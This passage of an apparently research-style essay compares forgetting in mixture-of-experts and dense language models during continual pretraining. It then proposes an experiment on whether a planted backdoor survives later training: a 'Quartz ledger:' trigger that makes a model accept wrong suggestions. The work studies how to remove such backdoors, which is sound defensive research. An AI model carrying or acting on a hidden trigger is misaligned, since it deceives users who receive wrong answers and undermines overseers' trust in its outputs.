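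## How much sparsity adds when the data are held fixed

An experimenter can measure what sparsity contributes by training a dense model and an MoE model on the same later data and comparing how much each loses. DES-MoE and sparse memory fine-tuning do not provide this comparison because they also restrict which weights can change. Two recent studies come closer, but both measure broad abilities and neither includes a trigger.

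### English models trained on German and code

Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, pretrained a dense model with 570 million parameters and four MoE models on 400 billion tokens of English web text. They then trained each on another 200 billion tokens of German web text or code. The MoE models have about 2 billion parameters but use only about 500 million for each token, so they need roughly as much computation per token as the dense model.

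Two of the MoE models have a Switch design, with eight full-sized experts per layer, one of them active. The other two have a granular design, with 31 smaller experts, three of them active, and one shared expert that always runs. The earlier calculation of how often two tokens share an expert used this granular layout. In each pair, one model balances its experts with a penalty in the loss, and the other uses the Sinkhorn procedure, which adjusts the router's probabilities directly so that the experts receive similar numbers of tokens.

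Some runs replayed English text from the original training data. The total stayed at 200 billion tokens, so a German run with 40% replay used 80 billion tokens of English and 120 billion of German. Thérien and colleagues define forgetting as the rise in loss on unseen English text.

| Model | English loss before | Rise after German, no replay (published) | Rise after German, no replay (from the model's own start) | Rise after German, 40% replay | Rise after code, 30% replay |
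|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.881 | 1.399 | 1.147 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Switch, Sinkhorn | 2.711 | 1.180 | 1.099 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Switch, penalty | 2.699 | 1.152 | 1.083 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Granular, Sinkhorn | 2.664 | 1.071 | 1.037 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Granular, penalty | 2.653 | 1.055 | 1.032 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

The published figures for the runs without replay imply that sparsity reduced forgetting by 16% to 25%. But they calculate forgetting by subtracting 2.630 from every model's final loss, and 2.630 is the English loss of a different MoE model, which trained on English and code together. The dense model started at 2.881, so this calculation overstates its forgetting by about 0.25. Measured from each model's own starting loss, sparsity reduced forgetting by only 4% to 10%.

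The dense model's loss rose by 1.147, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by 68%. The drop was 64% to 67% in the MoE models. All five models therefore lost most of their ability to predict English.

With 40% replay, the rise was 36% to 44% smaller in the MoE models than in the dense one. This relative difference is larger than without replay, but the absolute difference is smaller (0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.05 to 0.12). After training on code with 30% replay, the rise was 15% to 25% smaller in the MoE models.

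Replay reduced forgetting far more than sparsity did, by 94% in the dense model and about 96% in the MoE models. The dense model with replay forgot about one sixteenth as much as the best MoE model without replay. But replay left less room for German data, so the final German loss rose from 1.279 to 1.367 in the dense model and from 1.028 to 1.099 in the granular model with a penalty.

These percentages compare particular amounts of each remedy. A 40% replay share is large, and a sparser MoE model might have forgotten less. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more replay consistently helped models of a given size. But for large models that already used 25% replay, using extra computation to enlarge the model helped more than using it for more replay. Replay at 25% raises the computation needed for each new token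 by a third, and replay at 50% doubles it. The case for adding replay rather than changing the architecture is therefore strongest for the first portion of replayed data.

### The choice of starting point

The advantage of the MoE models with replay also depends on which version of each model counts as the starting point. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss. Thérien and colleagues saved each model before and after this step. They began the later training from the versions saved before it, and lowered the learning rate at the end of that training.

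The published comparison thus compares an unfinished model with a finished one. Lowering the learning rate in pretraining reduced the English loss by about 0.07 in the MoE models and 0.056 in the dense model. If it had a similar effect at the end of later training, it would have hidden more forgetting in the MoE models than in the dense one. For the runs with replay, the table avoids this problem by comparing finished models from before and after the later training. It also gives the change in average accuracy on ten English benchmarks.

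| Model | Finished English loss before | Rise after German | Rise after code | Benchmark change after German (points) | Benchmark change after code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.825 | 0.121 | 0.114 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Switch, Sinkhorn | 2.640 | 0.109 | 0.117 | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| Switch, penalty | 2.628 | 0.113 | 0.121 | −3.2 | −1.9 |
| Granular, Sinkhorn | 2.595 | 0.106 | 0.113 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
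| Granular, penalty | 2.582 | 0.108 | 0.117 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

On this basis, sparsity reduced forgetting by 7% to 12% after training on German and made almost no difference after training on code. Replay removed about 90% of the forgetting in every model. The MoE models lost more benchmark accuracy than the dense one, though they started 4 to 6 points higher and so had more to lose. The benchmark averages are also noisy. For instance, the penalty-balanced Switch model lost almost 9 points on a single set of medical questions after training on German.

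Thérien and colleagues describe the MoE models as only slightly better at avoiding forgetting. The paper gives one result per model and doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so differences of about 0.01 may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that sparsity did not make forgetting much worse, which had been a concern because a router might adapt to new data and misdirect old inputs.

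### Routing after the change of data

The routers adjusted quickly to the new language. Thérien and colleagues measured the largest share of tokens that any one expert in a layer received. When German replaced English, this share rose only slightly in the Sinkhorn models. It jumped in the models with a balancing penalty, but returned to a well-balanced level within 500 training steps, which is about a billion tokens, or 0.5% of the later training. An expert that received few or none of the first German tokens would therefore not have stayed idle for long, as expected from load balancing.

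The router also spread English text fairly evenly across the experts after the model was trained on German without replay, except in the first layer. But the model's English predictions had become much worse, so an even load doesn't show that the experts have kept what they learned.

Thérien and colleagues also compared which experts each token was routed to before and after later training. In the granular model with a penalty, the share of unchanged choices was consistently 10 to 15 percentage points lower without replay than with it. The choices changed most in the earliest layers. These results fit the idea that routing changes contribute to forgetting, but replay also altered the experts and the shared parameters, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

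### A comparison with similar starting losses

A model that starts with a lower loss may have more to forget, so differences in initial loss can distort comparisons of forgetting. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing models with similar initial losses. The dense model has 1.1 billion parameters, and the MoE model has 2.4 billion, of which about 500 million are active for each token. Their English losses before later training were 2.779 and 2.810.

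They trained separate copies of each model on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German. A second set of runs replaced about 25% of the new tokens with original English text. The table shows the rise in English loss.

| New data | Dense, no replay | MoE, no replay | Reduction from sparsity | Dense, 25% replay | MoE, 25% replay | Reduction from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
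| Books | 0.252 | 0.229 | 9% | 0.058 | 0.053 | 9% |
| Mathematics | 0.134 | 0.110 | 18% | 0.063 | 0.057 | 10% |
| Code | 0.385 | 0.296 | 23% | 0.106 | 0.091 | 14% |
| German | 0.494 | 0.410 | 17% | 0.120 | 0.102 | 15% |
| Average | 0.316 | 0.261 | 17% | 0.087 | 0.076 | 13% |

The MoE model forgot less in all eight comparisons. It improved on the new data by an average of 0.734, compared with 0.735 for the dense model, so it did not forget less simply because it learned less. Replay reduced forgetting by about 72% in the dense model and 71% in the MoE model, again far more than sparsity did. Each result comes from a single run, but all eight favor the MoE model, so chance is a less likely explanation here than for the smallest differences in the German and code study.

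Chu and colleagues froze the MoE model's router while training everything else, which may have favored the MoE model. Training the other parts still changed the router's inputs, which changed 22% of expert assignments on the new data. When the router was trained too, 31% changed.

The study also tested whether routing attention as well as the feed-forward layers reduces forgetting. Its new architecture, NESTOR, divides attention into eight columns with separate parameters and sends each token to some of them. In a simplified mathematical model of this design, a column that the new data never reach does not change, so it forgets nothing. In the trained models, NESTOR forgot only 3% less than the ordinary MoE model without replay and 5% less with it.

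The gain may have been small partly because the columns did not separate the datasets. Chu and colleagues calculated how much a token's routing reveals about which of five datasets it came from. Fully identifying the dataset would take 2.32 bits. The choice of column provided 0.05 bits on average, and the choice of expert in the ordinary MoE model provided 0.25. English and German could therefore share many parameters even though every layer had a router.

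### Separation or size

Both studies compare models that differ in size as well as sparsity. Thérien and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to the MoE models' larger total parameter count. If they are right, a dense model with 2 billion parameters might retain as much, though it would need more computation per token.

The evidence on size is mixed. Thérien and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models forgot less. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) separates the change in loss during later training into an effect of the learning rate and an effect of the shift to new data. The effect of the data shift depended exponentially on the share of replayed data but was the same across the model sizes tested. This counts against size as a full explanation, but a result about ordinary models may not carry over to experts that receive only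 some of the tokens.

A similar problem affects *Mixture of Chapters* (2026), which adds a learned memory to a transformer and compares it with a dense transformer that uses the same amount of computation in pretraining. After heavy instruction tuning, the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell by 6.7 points in the dense model and 2.7 in the model with memory. The dense model ended at 25.1%, about what guessing would achieve with four options, so its drop may understate how much it lost. But the added memory also gives the model more room to store information, so the result does not show that separation caused the smaller drop.

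Researchers at Tohoku University and the research institute RIKEN kept the total size fixed instead. 杉本, 李 and colleagues (2026), in *MoEアーキテクチャによる破滅的忘却の抑制効果の評価*, trained three models with 950 million parameters each. They differ mainly in how they divide their feed-forward layers:

| Experts per layer | Experts active per token | Share of feed-forward weights active | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
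| 1 (dense) | 1 | 100% | 950 million |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 340 million |
| 64 | 2 | 3.1% | 170 million |

The models first trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text and then on another 5 billion from the same collection. The researchers looked for names from Wikipedia titles that were relatively common in the first part and relatively rare in the second. To test recall, they gave a model the 32 tokens before such a name in its training text and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it wrote.

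Recall was measured only on the examples each model had answered correctly after the first part, so it started at 100%. Early in the second part, it fell to about 85% in all three models. It stayed higher in the models with more experts. The architectural explanation predicts this difference, and a larger total size cannot explain it.

杉本 and colleagues nevertheless decline to conclude that MoE models forget less. Later in training, recall rose slightly, which suggests that the test also measures general improvement, and the curves differ from those in the earlier study that introduced the test. A second measure, the share of the 32 tokens after a name that the model reproduced exactly, stayed between about 8% and 9% and fluctuated too much to show a difference. The conference also published the paper without peer review.

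Selecting only correct answers makes the early drop harder to interpret. Some of those answers were probably near ties between the right name and another word, which almost any further training could reverse. Each model also has its own test set of about 1,900 examples, so one set may contain more near ties than another. The early drop therefore combines real forgetting with this selection effect, and either could cause a difference between models.

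The model with 64 experts has the same total size as the dense one but uses less than a fifth as many parameters for each token. It may learn the second part differently for that reason, and a model that learns less also tends to forget less. A single dense model cannot match an MoE model in both total and active parameters, so a fair comparison needs two dense models, one matched on each.

### From broad abilities to a trigger

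In these studies, replay provides agreeing coverage of abilities that the developers wanted to keep. Replay would affect an unwanted conditional behavior differently. Replaying ordinary English without "Quartz ledger:" would not directly reinforce the Quito answer, while replaying the original backdoor examples would preserve it. A developer who wants to remove the behavior needs contrary coverage, which none of the studies tested.

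The interference formula gives some reason to expect a similarly large effect from contrary data, because the self-term that lets a replayed example restore an old answer also lets a contrary example remove it. But the size of that effect depends on how many contrary examples there are and how strongly the model already prefers its answer, so the reduction of about 95% from replay is not an estimate of how quickly contrary training would remove a backdoor.

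The small effect of sparsity may not carry over to a trigger either. A response to one phrase probably depends on less of the network than predicting English does, so sparsity could protect it better. But sparsity could also protect it less, because the phrase comes before ordinary questions and the model may process both with the same experts.

No published experiment appears to have compared dense and sparse models both with and without the trigger in the later training data. Such an experiment could use the Peru model and its "Quartz ledger:" trigger.

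### An experiment that crosses architecture and data

The experiment needs three models: an MoE model with, for example, 2 billion total parameters and 500 million active ones, a dense model with 500 million parameters, and a dense model with 2 billion. All three would train on the same original data and receive the same backdoor. If the MoE model kept the behavior better than the small dense model but no better than the large one, total size would be enough to explain the difference. If it kept the behavior better than both, neither the total nor the active parameter count alone would explain the difference.

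The experimenter would then train copies of each model on one of three datasets of equal length:

| Dataset | Contents | Coverage of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Only recipes | Absent |
| Plain questions | 99% recipes and 1% questions with a wrong suggestion and the correct answer as the target | Absent, but with similar inputs |
| Contrary | The same as plain questions, with "Quartz ledger:" in front of each question | Contrary |

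The last two datasets differ only in whether they include the trigger phrase, so comparing them isolates its effect. Comparing recipes with plain questions shows how much training on inputs that only resemble the trigger changes the model's response to it.

Half of the runs would train all the weights. The other half would freeze the embeddings, attention, normalization and router, and train only the experts or, in the dense models, the feed-forward layers. Comparing the two halves would measure the damage from changes to the shared parts, including attention, which Chen and colleagues froze. Three models, three datasets and two training rules make 18 combinations.

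Tokens can be sent to different experts even when the router is frozen, as the changed assignments in the NESTOR study show. Additional MoE runs could therefore record which experts each token used before later training and force the model to keep using them. This would separate the effects of damage to the experts from those of changes in routing.

The models should also begin with equally strong backdoors. Success rates near 100% hide differences in strength, so the experimenter should match the models on how far, on average, the suggested answer's score exceeds the correct answer's. The experimenter should then compare the models at the same loss on recipes, so that slow learning is not mistaken for good retention.

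Before the later training, the experimenter could check whether the router receives enough information to separate the two kinds of question. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the router's inputs and could identify features such as a text's source and stance. If a similar classifier could not detect "Quartz ledger:", we shouldn't expect a linear router to separate the inputs either. Recording the inner products between trigger prompts and recipes would show how much of the interference comes from shared parameters and how much from experts.

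### Measuring survival

The outcome should measure the response to the trigger and not a general tendency to accept wrong suggestions. Let *a* be the share of prompts with the phrase on which the model gives the suggested wrong answer, and *b* the same share without the phrase. With 0 for before later training and 1 for after it,

survival = (a₁ − b₁) / (a₀ − b₀)

Suppose the model accepts 98% of wrong suggestions with the phrase and 8% without it, a difference of 90 percentage points. If the figures after later training are 71% and 8%, the difference is 63 points and survival is 63/90, or 0.70. If they are instead 98% and 53%, survival is 0.50, because the phrase makes half as much difference as before, even though the model still accepts almost every wrong suggestion with the phrase.

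The contribution of sparsity is then a difference within one dataset:

contribution of sparsity = survival in the MoE model − survival in the dense model

The experimenter would calculate sparsity's contribution separately for each dataset, dense model and rule about frozen weights. Comparing an MoE model trained on recipes with a dense model trained on contrary examples would mix the effect of sparsity with the effect of the data. Averaging over the datasets would also mix them, because a large contribution from sparsity in one dataset could hide the absence of any in another.

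The experimenter should measure survival at several points during training, since every model may eventually lose the behavior under contrary coverage. A short retraining test at the end would show whether a behavior that has disappeared from the outputs remains in the parameters. If 20 examples restore it in one model and it takes 500 in another, the first probably kept more of it. For an MoE model, the experimenter could also restore the original expert assignments on trigger prompts. If the Quito answer returned, the change in routing had hidden the behavior without erasing it.

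### What each view predicts

The two explanations predict different patterns across the datasets. The survival values below are invented to illustrate those patterns. They show how much of the behavior remains after enough contrary training to remove it from the dense model.

| View | Recipes, dense | Recipes, MoE | Contribution of sparsity | Contrary, dense | Contrary, MoE | Contribution of sparsity |
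|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters protect against unrelated data | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Separate parameters protect even when the trigger appears | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Absence of the trigger is enough | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The self-term in the interference formula supports the prediction that sparsity adds no lasting insulation when the training data include contrary examples for the trigger. If the MoE model still had a large advantage, something else would have to explain it, such as a router that sends the trigger to new experts and leaves the old ones intact. Sparsity could also reduce insulation. If only the trigger reaches a particular expert, recipes don't pull that expert's weights in other directions, and contrary examples may correct it faster than they correct shared weights in a dense model.

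With recipes alone, sparsity could still add anything from no protection to nearly full protection. Plain questions are a harder test of the architectural view. If the router sends a question to the same experts with or without the phrase, the MoE model should lose about as much of the behavior as a dense one. If sparsity still adds a lot of protection, the router has learned to treat the phrase as a distinct kind of input.

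The frozen runs test where any remaining damage comes from. If shared parameters cause most of it, freezing them should bring survival in the MoE model close to 1 after training on recipes, while the dense models should still change because every recipe uses their feed-forward layers. If the MoE model loses just as much of the behavior with the shared parameters frozen, training on recipes must be changing the experts that produce the behavior or other experts that affect the trigger prompts.

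The experiment will detect a modest contribution from sparsity only if the dense model loses a substantial part of the behavior. In several of the comparisons on English text, sparsity prevented 10% to 20% of the loss. At that rate, if survival in the dense model is 0.90, sparsity adds only 0.01 to 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 200 runs of each model. If longer or more intensive training on recipes lowers survival in the dense model to 0.50, sparsity adds 0.05 to 0.10, and 8 to 32 runs of each model are enough.
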